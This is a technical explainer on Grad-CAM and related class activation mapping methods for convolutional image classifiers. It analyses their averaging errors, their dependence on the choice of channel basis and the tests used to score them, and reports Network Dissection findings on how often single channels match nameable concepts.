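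The same problem with overlap affects the box tests mentioned earlier, in which Selvaraju and colleagues changed one step of Grad-CAM at a time. The full results include two changes to the backward pass:

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the mean | 59.96% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Guided backward pass | 59.14% |
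| No final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Deconvolution backward pass | 83.95% |

The fourth and last rows change how gradients travel back through the head's ReLUs. The deconvolution version passes back only positive gradients, and the guided version does so only where the activation is also positive. The guided version gave slightly better boxes, but Selvaraju and colleagues found it worse at distinguishing classes. They suggest that taking the maximum gradient did worse than taking the mean because the maximum is less robust to noise.

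Each of these versions reduces a channel's gradients to a single number, so none keeps the local values. The small gap between mean and maximum pooling therefore doesn't show how much a map would improve without pooling.

### Highlighting what the network cannot see

The error is easiest to see when part of the feature map has no connection to the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one fully connected layer. They set all weights from the lower half of the pooled feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the image had no effect on the output, apart from a narrow strip at the border. They proved that, for random starting weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image patch is not completely black, including where the image has no effect on the output.

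The final ReLU accounts for much of this result. With random weights, Grad-CAM's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive at any position, and setting the negative values to zero leaves a positive average. The theorem shows that the map doesn't reflect the missing connections, but it provides little information about trained networks.

They trained a version of VGG16, an older network with three fully connected layers, on ImageNet. They fixed at zero the weights connecting the first of these layers to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect any class score. The network still reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

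The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. Each picture in one set was made by joining two photographs, and the other set was made with an image generator. Each heatmap's score was the share of its overall magnitude, computed from squared values, that fell in the unseen strip. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 out of 100 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated pictures. A uniformly bright map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part, but only HiResCAM achieved the correct score of 0.

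HiResCAM avoids the strip because a missing connection has a gradient of exactly zero, however many layers the head has. But its maps were blank over 61% of the photograph, although only 24% was hidden from the network. HiResCAM correctly assigned the evidence to the five rows of the feature map that remained connected. Those rows have receptive fields that reach well into the middle of the picture, but enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph placed all the evidence near the top.

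Few real networks have a completely disconnected region, so we can't use these scores to estimate how large the error usually is. But they do show that a bright Grad-CAM region doesn't prove the network used that region.

### Deeper heads and earlier layers

Draelos and Carin's proof covers only networks whose head is one fully connected layer. They point out that with more fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations. When a reliable explanation matters, they recommend CAM with a pooling head, or HiResCAM with a head of one fully connected layer.

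A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and a nonlinear head may respond quite differently to a large one. Suppose a head computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of a wheel detector at two positions. With no wheels the score is 0, and with one or two wheels it is 1. If both activations are 1, a slight change in either makes no difference, so both gradients are zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would both produce a blank map, although the wheels account for the entire score. Keeping the local gradients removes the averaging error, but it can't fix this.

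Using an earlier convolutional layer has the same effect as adding layers to the head, because every layer after the chosen one counts as part of the head. Averaging can therefore lose something at a ResNet's earlier layers, even though it loses nothing at the last feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a 200-layer ResNet that could locate both a cat and a dog in one photograph. Grad-CAM found the animals throughout the last group of layers but failed in earlier groups. The maps changed little between neighbouring layers and more where the network reduced the dimensions of its features. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers followed a similar pattern.

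Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the decline to the features themselves, since early layers have small receptive fields and respond to local detail. Averaging may also contribute. A channel that detects edges is active all over a photograph, and later layers might use edges on the dog's ears to raise the "dog" score and edges on the sofa to lower it, which a single average can't represent. Comparing layers doesn't separate these explanations, because the features and the head change together. Running both methods at the same early layer would at least show how much the averaging changes the map.

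*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps at one layer for two malicious programs converted into images. The maps looked very similar. It predicts larger differences at intermediate layers. Two examples are too few to generalise from, and a pooling head would make the maps identical anyway.

### Can tests of the heatmap detect the error?

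The best-known tests of heatmaps check whether they depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. A method whose heatmap barely changes can't be explaining anything the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

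Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps together. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. Grad-CAM's pass was slightly less clear on one of the four similarity measures, which compares the visual structure of two images. By that measure, its maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

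Passing these tests shows that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's weights. The average of a channel's gradients also depends on those weights, so a map can change completely when the weights change and still put evidence in the wrong place. The ImageNet network in these tests, Inception v3, also ends in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients at its last layer caused no error that the tests could have detected.

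The outcome of such tests also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the modified checks. Grad-CAM also passed such a test in *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a small network for recognising plant diseases. The network's maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomised its head and final group of layers.

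Masking tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. A deletion test hides parts of the image, starting with those brightest in the map, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the brightest regions first. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.888 on insertion, where higher is better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.110 and 0.774. Because both methods give each channel one number, this comparison can't show what is lost by averaging.

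The same study multiplied each image by its heatmap and recorded the drop in the model's confidence, which was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. *AgroVisNet* found drops of 41.5% and 61.6% in the same kind of test. This measure favours broad maps because they leave more of the picture visible. In the sign language study, the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and somewhat more, while the Grad-CAM++ maps stayed on the fingers. If averaging makes highlights larger, it could improve this score without making the explanation more accurate.

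*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check on the tests used to score explanation methods. It compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. One network, ResNet-50, has a pooling head, so its Grad-CAM map splits the class score exactly before the ReLU. Yet Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored only 0.016 for faithfulness correlation, a common measure that alters random sets of input values and compares the change in the output with the heatmap. All methods scored close to zero on all networks, and a statistical test found no evidence of any difference between them (p = 0.57). Each step altered only 224 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this standard set-up.

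Their location tests had a different weakness. On ResNet-50, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the object's bounding box in 98% of photographs, but a random point would do so about 60% of the time. Eight of the 11 applicable methods also reached at least 92%. When they used exact outlines instead of boxes, only 58% of the map's total brightness lay on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. The 42% outside the object isn't necessarily an error, because the network may have used the background.

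*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 90 versions of three convolutional networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. Faithfulness correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy here either. The study found more faithful explanations for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt than for VGG16, and attributes this to their more complex architectures. The difference could also come from the classification heads, since ResNet50 and ConvNeXt pool before classifying and VGG16 uses fully connected layers. The three networks differ in too many other ways for this result to establish the cause.

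In one direct comparison, Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients, scored better than HiResCAM, which does not. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested both methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They hid patches by blocking them inside the transformer's attention calculation instead of replacing their pixels. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.417 for HiResCAM, and 0.637 on insertion, where higher is better, against 0.583.

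The results depended heavily on the choice of test. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, the two methods had deletion scores of 0.347 and 0.358, close to the 0.355 from hiding patches at random. They also made versions of both methods that combined the maps for all classes and used absolute gradients. Of these, HiResCAM had the better deletion score, 0.421 against 0.475. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. Its head was also far more complicated than one fully connected layer, so HiResCAM's guarantee did not apply.

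Noise in the gradients could explain why averaging helped. Nishankar and colleagues, in an analysis of transformers, argue that Grad-CAM's spatial average cancels random fluctuations in the gradients. If a channel has roughly the same effect everywhere and its local gradients vary randomly around that value, their mean estimates the effect better than any single gradient does. But with one fully connected layer, the local gradients are the weights the network applied, so averaging them can only make the map a less accurate account of the computation. In deeper heads, some of the variation reflects how the network uses position and some may be noise, and no test here separates the two. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, lists causal faithfulness among the field's open challenges. It also notes that studies use different layers, thresholds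 and ways of hiding pixels, which makes their scores hard to compare.

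## Which variants of Grad-CAM depend on the choice of channels?

Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM depend on the choice of channels. Rewriting a layer's activations in another basis and adjusting the head to match leaves the network's class scores unchanged but changes the heatmaps these four methods produce. XGrad-CAM depends on the basis only for certain heads, and Eigen-CAM's heatmaps change only under certain changes of basis. Two lesser-known variants that integrate gradients don't depend on the basis.

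*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) gives the form that nearly all these methods share, a weighted sum of feature maps with either one weight per channel or one for every position in each channel. Grad-CAM gets its weights by averaging gradients, and mixing the channels before averaging gives the same result as mixing them after. The variants that depend on the choice of channels apply a step to each channel separately for which the order does matter, such as setting negative gradients to zero, deleting the channel or turning it into a mask.

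### Small patterns and Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay and colleagues developed Grad-CAM++ because they thought Grad-CAM highlighted small patterns too weakly. Their toy example has three feature maps of 80 positions each, with patterns covering 15, 4 and 2 positions. In each map, the activation and the gradient of the class score are both 1 where the pattern is present and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all 80 positions, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest pattern therefore appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, even though each activation in the smallest affects the score just as much.

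Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. In the toy example, it divides each channel's summed gradients by the number of positions where the gradient is 1, so every channel has a weight of 1 and all three patterns are equally bright.

The problem doesn't arise with a pooling head, where the size of a pattern doesn't affect the weight. HiResCAM also solves it for other heads by keeping the local gradients. It multiplies an activation of 1 by a gradient of 1 at each active position, so all three patterns are equally bright. Since HiResCAM passes the basis test, small patterns don't by themselves justify using a method that fails it.

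### What happens when negative gradients are dropped

For real networks, Grad-CAM++ uses a more complicated formula. If $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the class score at one position of channel $k$, the channel's weight is, up to a factor that all channels share,

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}), \qquad \alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3 \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

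Where the gradient isn't zero, $\alpha^k_{ij}$ simplifies to $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab})$. In the toy example, the weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The smallest pattern is still fainter than the largest, but only by a factor of about 1.8.

Grad-CAM++ depends on the choice of channels because its ReLU discards negative gradients before summing. With a pooling head, a channel with a negative class weight therefore gets zero weight. A channel with a positive class weight $w$ and mean activation $m$ gets the weight $w/(2 + wm)$.

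In the earlier cat network, channel 1 responds to both the face and the wheel and has a class weight of 1. Channel 2 responds only to the wheel and has a class weight of −1. Grad-CAM++ gives channel 1 a weight of 0.4 and channel 2 a weight of 0, so the map is 0.4 at both the face and the wheel. When the channels are recombined into a face channel and a wheel channel, the map is about 0.44 at the face and 0 at the wheel.

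*Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) drops negative gradients on the usual intuition that they mark places where features of another class are present. This intuition relies on the channel premise and fails in the cat network, where channel 2's negative weight only cancels channel 1's response to wheels.

In a pooling network, dropping negative gradients would not change the Grad-CAM map if no two channels were ever active at the same position. The value at each position would be one activation times one weight, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU would already remove it if the weight were negative. When channels overlap, a negative term may cancel a positive one, so dropping it can change the map.

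### Is Grad-CAM++ more than Grad-CAM with positive gradients?

Lerma and Lucas found that Grad-CAM++ is, in practice, mostly equivalent to a much simpler method, which they call Grad-CAM⁺. This method sets negative gradients to zero and then takes the plain average. Some software already uses it under the name Grad-CAM.

The two methods differ only in the factors $\alpha^k_{ij}$, which are nearly constant in practice. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, most of them lay between 0.48 and 0.53 for one sample photograph. Lerma and Lucas found the same concentration around 1/2 over 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. A constant factor has no effect on the displayed map. It also can't correct for the size of a pattern, so with factors near 1/2 the toy example's weights would return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2.

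They then multiplied photographs by their heatmaps, ran the results through the network and compared the probabilities it gave to the right class. They used the 4,219 photographs for which that probability had originally been above 0.5. The table shows the average ratio between methods, calculated as a geometric mean:

| Comparison | Gradients of the raw class score | Gradients of the softmax probability |
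|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ to Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore comes from dropping negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas also point out that in the Grad-CAM++ paper's tests, the method did much worse when negative gradients were kept. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM⁺ match less closely on individual photographs. With gradients of the raw score, the logarithm of their ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41, or a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

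The higher probabilities don't show that the maps became more accurate. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so dropping negative gradients can raise values in the map but never lower them. This tends to produce a broader map, and broader maps score higher on this kind of test anyway.

Lerma and Lucas also find serious faults in the derivation of the $\alpha^k_{ij}$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start by requiring that the class score equal a weighted sum of the channels' total activations. This gives one equation per class but an unknown for every position of every channel, so there are infinitely many solutions. To pick one, they differentiate the equation twice while treating the unknowns as constants, even though the unknowns depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when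 the answer is $\alpha = x$.

The final formula also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The derivation applies an exponential to the class score, $\exp(S)$, but $\exp(\lambda S)$ would be equally legitimate for any positive $\lambda$ and would give different weights.

Finally, the denominator can come close to zero. Lerma and Lucas found values of $\alpha^k_{ij}$ as extreme as −83.78 and 42.94 in a single photograph, and about −1.4 million and 559,000 over the whole test set. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. It argues that the ratio and the treatment of negative gradients can make a Grad-CAM++ map jump after a small change to the image or the network's weights, so the method doesn't generally meet the paper's conditions for a reliable explanation. Part of that conclusion is unrelated to jumps, because one of the conditions applies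 only to lists of input features, not to heatmaps.

### Deleting one channel at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, avoid gradients altogether. They set one channel to zero, run the rest of the network again and see how much the class score falls. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula for the weight as

$$\alpha_k = \frac{y - y_{-k}}{y}$$

where $y$ is the original class score and $y_{-k}$ is the score without channel $k$. Desai and Ramaswamy's argument for the method is that it measures a channel's actual effect, whereas a gradient can make an unimportant channel look important.

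In the cat network, the score is 0.25. Removing channel 1 lowers it to −0.25, and removing channel 2 raises it to 0.5. The weights are therefore 2 and −1, and the map is 2 at the face and 1 at the wheel. In the recombined network, removing the face channel reduces the score to 0 and removing the wheel channel changes nothing, so the weights are 1 and 0 and the map is 0 at the wheel.

Ablation-CAM fails here because it counts the size of the activations twice. In a pooling network without a bias, deleting a channel lowers the score by the channel's class weight times its mean activation. Ablation-CAM then multiplies this drop by the feature map, which contains the same activations. Channel 1 has twice the mean activation of channel 2, so its positive contribution at the wheel is twice as large as the negative contribution that should cancel it.

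Dividing the drop in score by the channel's total activation fixes this. The weights become 0.25 and −0.25, and the wheel gets 0 again. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) proves that in pooling networks, this normalised version of Ablation-CAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM. In these networks, it therefore passes the basis test even though it deletes channels one by one. With a nonlinear head, the effect of deleting a channel may depend on the other channels, so the maps are no longer guaranteed to match.

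Another variant, LIFT-CAM, uses SHAP values, which average a channel's effect over many combinations of the other channels being present or absent. In a pooling network, a channel has the same effect regardless of which others are present, so its SHAP value is its own contribution to the score. Using these values directly as weights gives the same map as Ablation-CAM, up to a constant factor, and the map highlights the wheel in the cat network.

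*FD-CAM* (2022) switches groups of channels off and on together and combines the changes in score with gradient-based weights. *Cluster-CAM* assigns weights to clusters of feature maps. Groups can capture effects that appear only when several channels change together, but they still consist of the network's original channels. Grouping can also make the heatmap in the cat example worse. If channels 1 and 2 formed one group with a shared positive weight, their maps would add up at the wheel, making it twice as bright as the face.

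### Using a channel as a mask

Score-CAM relies on individual channels even more directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. They multiply the photograph by this grid, which darkens everything outside the channel's active regions, and run the result through the network. If $s_k$ is the class score for the masked photograph minus the score for a baseline image, the channel's weight is

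$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the original feature maps, followed by a ReLU. The weights come from a softmax over channels rather than classes. They are therefore all positive, so a channel can have less weight than another but can't be treated as evidence against the class.

Suppose that in the cat network, masking a cell sets its activations to zero and a blank baseline scores 0. Channel 1's mask keeps the face and the wheel, and the score is 0.25. Channel 2's mask keeps only the wheel, and the score is 0. The channel weights are about 0.56 and 0.44, so the map is 0.56 at the face and 1 at the wheel, which is now the brightest part.

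The recombined version gives 0.56 at the face and 0.44 at the wheel. The wheel remains visible even with perfectly clean channels because the two scores are so close that the softmax hardly separates them. If all scores were 20 times larger, the wheel would almost disappear in the recombined version, which would give 0.993 at the face and 0.007 at the wheel. The original channels would still give 1 at the wheel.

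Wang and colleagues motivate Score-CAM with a failure of Grad-CAM that they call false confidence. In one photograph, Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight highlighted the animal's head, but keeping only that region raised the class score less than keeping only the region highlighted by either of the other channels. They conclude that gradients are a poor measure of a channel's importance.

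This is a fair objection to ranking channels by weight, but a correct heatmap could still show false confidence. A channel's weight partly reflects the scale of its filter's outputs, which is lost when the mask's values run from 0 to 1. The mask also lets through everything else in the channel's active region, so the test measures the whole region's effect on the score, not just the channel's.

Score-CAM's heatmap depends on the scale of each channel, because the method rescales the feature maps to make masks but then adds up the maps without rescaling them. If a filter's outputs grew tenfold and the next layer's weights shrank to compensate, the mask and its score would stay the same, but the channel's contribution to the heatmap would become ten times larger. Ablation-CAM has the same problem, because deleting the channel would lower the score by the same amount as before the change.

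The method is also slow because it runs the network once per channel. In benchmarks for *torch cam*, a software library for these methods, Score-CAM took about 305 milliseconds per map on a GPU and Grad-CAM took 3.7, both with the small network ResNet-18. On a CPU, they took 6.8 seconds and 0.04 seconds.

### XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

XGrad-CAM, the method proposed in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, averages a channel's gradients but gives more weight to positions where the channel is more active:

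$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}\, g^k_{ij}$$

In the earlier example of a fully connected head, XGrad-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of 6, the gradient in its only active cell, instead of 3, the average gradient. Each channel's part of the map now has the same sum as its cell-by-cell products of gradient and activation, which removes the error that averaging caused in the total.

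With a pooling head, each channel's gradient is the same at every position, so XGrad-CAM is the same as Grad-CAM. The wheel in the cat network therefore gets 0 in both versions. With other heads, XGrad-CAM can fail the basis test, because it uses the activations to average the gradients, and the activations change when the channels do.

XGrad-CAM depends on the choice of channels, as an example with two positions, left and right, shows. Channel A has an activation of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and channel B has the reverse. A fully connected layer adds twice A's activation on the left to B's activation on the right, so the score is 3. XGrad-CAM correctly gives 2 on the left and 1 on the right. If we replace A with the sum of A and B, and adjust the layer so that the score stays the same, XGrad-CAM gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right, which reverses the order but keeps the total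 at 3. Grad-CAM doesn't depend on the choice of channels. It gives 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right in both versions, though these add up to only half the score.

LayerCAM drops the averaging and keeps a separate weight for each position. MMClassification's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a software guide, describes it as weighting the activations by their positive gradients:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}\right)$$

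Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce usable maps at several layers and combine them, so that the fine detail of earlier layers sharpens the coarse regions from the last one. Their goal is to locate objects precisely, in some cases down to the pixel.

Without the inner ReLU, LayerCAM would be HiResCAM followed by a final ReLU. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which uses both methods to explain the detection of animals in aerial photographs, treats them together because neither averages gradients over the image. But they differ on the basis test. In the cat network, LayerCAM drops channel 2 and makes the wheel as bright as the face, while HiResCAM gives the wheel a brightness of 0.

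### Integrating gradients without separating channels

A variant of Grad-CAM can fix problems with gradients without treating channels one at a time. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) addresses cases where a gradient is close to zero even though the feature matters. It computes Grad-CAM maps for a series of images that change gradually from a baseline into the photograph, then averages the maps. Each map passes the basis test, so their average does too.

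*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) integrates gradients to compute a separate contribution for each position rather than each channel. The method raises all activations together from a background level, usually zero, to their actual values, and adds up how much each position contributes to the change in the score along the way. Each position's contribution includes all its channels, so a change of basis makes no difference as long as the background changes with it.

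This method also handles the earlier example of a head that needs only one wheel, for which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produced blank maps when two wheels were present. As the activations rise from zero, the score increases until both activations reach half their final value, then stays at 1. Each wheel gets 0.5, and these add up to the score.

### Eigen-CAM and the size of the channels

Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor class scores. It arranges the activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per position and one column per channel, and finds the direction $v_1$ along which they are strongest overall. The map is the projection $Xv_1$. MMClassification describes Eigen-CAM as having "no class discrimination". Datature's *Understanding Your YOLOv8 Model with Eigen-CAM* says the method can produce heatmaps for every class, but the code it includes only lets users choose among directions, none of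 which is tied to a class.

A rotation of the channels, meaning a change of basis that preserves lengths and angles, leaves the Eigen-CAM map unchanged apart from a possible change of sign, because the strongest direction rotates with the activations. Other changes of basis can alter the map. For example, if one channel's activations become ten times larger, that channel may determine the strongest direction by itself.

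The recombination in the cat network isn't a rotation, so it can change Eigen-CAM's result. With the original channels, Eigen-CAM gives about 0.85 at the face and 1.38 at the wheel. After the recombination, the face and wheel are equally strong, so the method has no unique answer. Neither result measures evidence for "cat", because Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class weights.

Rotation and rescaling are both special cases of the general test. The last two columns of this table show whether each method's map survives them in any network, and the middle columns give the wheel's brightness relative to the face in the cat example:

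| Method | Original channels | Recombined channels | Same map after rescaling a channel? | Same map after rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| XGrad-CAM | 0 | 0 | Yes | With a pooling head |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | No | No |
| Score-CAM | 1.78 | 0.78 | No | No |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.62 | Undefined | No | Yes, up to sign |

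### Do the variants gain from interpretable channels?

Depending on the basis isn't necessarily a disadvantage. Every method in the table except Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM gives the wheel 0 once the channels are clean. If training produces channels that each carry one pattern, a method that relies on them might work well in practice and also fix other problems with gradients.

Score-CAM has the strongest published results of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested it on VGG16 with photographs from ImageNet:

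| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs with higher confidence (higher is better) | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Heatmap brightness inside the object's box (higher is better) | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

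The first four tests used 2,000 photographs. For the first two, Wang and colleagues masked each photograph with its heatmap and muted half of its pixels, which limits the advantage of very broad maps. The last test used 500 photographs in which the object filled at most half of the image.

These are clear improvements, but they have several possible causes. Score-CAM chooses its weights by masking photographs and measuring the class score. The first two tests do almost the same thing with the finished map, so Score-CAM can be expected to do well on them. The box test avoids this overlap, but a map can score well on it by outlining the whole object, even if the network used only part of it. VGG16 also has a fully connected head, so averaging the gradients may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage unrelated to how interpretable the channels are.

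Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lerma and Lucas measured how interpretable the channels were, so their results can't show whether the variants do better in networks with cleaner channels. A direct test would be to apply a random rotation to the channels of a trained network's last feature maps, adjust the head to match and repeat the benchmarks. Grad-CAM's results would stay the same. If Score-CAM or Grad-CAM++ did worse, the original channels must contribute something that random mixtures of them lack. The cause might still be simpler than the channels' meaning, because rotation also produces negative activations, which these methods weren't designed for.

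## How often does a single channel match a concept people can name?

In the late layers of the older networks that researchers have studied most, a large share of channels match a concept people can name, at least when only each channel's strongest activations are considered. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, people accepted a short description for 194 of the 256 channels. Few channels, if any, pass stricter tests, such as responding to most pictures of a concept and to little else. Still, single channels match concepts far more often than random mixtures of the same channels do.

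### How Network Dissection labels a channel

Most of the figures come from a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). It uses each channel to outline one concept in photographs and scores how well the outlines match the concept. It needs only the activations from running the network forward, not gradients or class scores.

The method also needs pictures with labelled regions. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts of six kinds: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

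For each channel $k$, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the channel's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image, filling in the values between grid cells by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
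5. Compare the masks with the labelled regions $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.

The comparison uses IoU, with both areas added up over the whole dataset before dividing:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same kind as $c$. The channel's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the channel counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues score a layer by counting the different concepts among its detectors, and they call this count the number of unique detectors.

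Suppose the dataset has only three images and the concept is "wheel". In the first image, the wheel covers 20 pixels and the channel's mask covers 12, of which 10 are on the wheel, so the union is 20 + 12 − 10 = 22 pixels. The second image has a 10-pixel wheel that the mask misses, which adds 10 to the union. The third has no wheel, but the mask covers 8 pixels of a dinner plate, which adds 8. Across all three images, the intersection is 10 pixels and the union is 40, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25.

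Among the best matches that Bau and colleagues illustrate, a train channel in a ResNet reached an intersection over union of 0.293, and the best house channel in a VGG-16 reached only 0.070. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because a mask and a concept of equal area reach it when only about 8% of the mask lies on the concept.

But a low score doesn't always mean a poor match. Each mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, which limits the IoU for large concepts. If sky filled a tenth of all pixels, a channel whose mask lay entirely within the sky would score only about 0.05.

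### How many channels get a label

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the original paper, describes a study in which people checked the labels. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. Online workers had written short descriptions of each channel after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other workers judged whether the descriptions were valid. For each channel with a valid description, workers then saw 15 images with highlighted patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. They didn't know whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied the phrase.

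| Layer | Channels with a valid human description | Share of layer | Votes accepting the human description | Votes accepting the Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

Multiplying 76% by 71% suggests that people would accept the automatic label for roughly half of all channels in the last layer. The kind of concept changes with depth. Of the 57 channels with valid descriptions in the first layer, 36 responded to colours and two to objects. In the fifth layer, 194 channels had valid descriptions, of which 114 responded to objects and 12 to colours.

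In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) counted the concepts that channels matched in a larger network, a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of place. They raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1% and used a separate image-segmentation network to outline 1,825 concepts. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each channel has one label, so at least 93 channels, or 18% of the layer, matched a concept. The actual share is higher because several channels matched the same concept. Two layers earlier, the channels matched fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25).

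Zhou and colleagues rank networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They acknowledge that this count may favour large networks. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to the number of channels in the layer.

The training task also affected the number and type of detectors. Networks trained on places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to predict the sound that accompanies a video, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these, trained to colour grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors, which is consistent with channels representing what the task requires.

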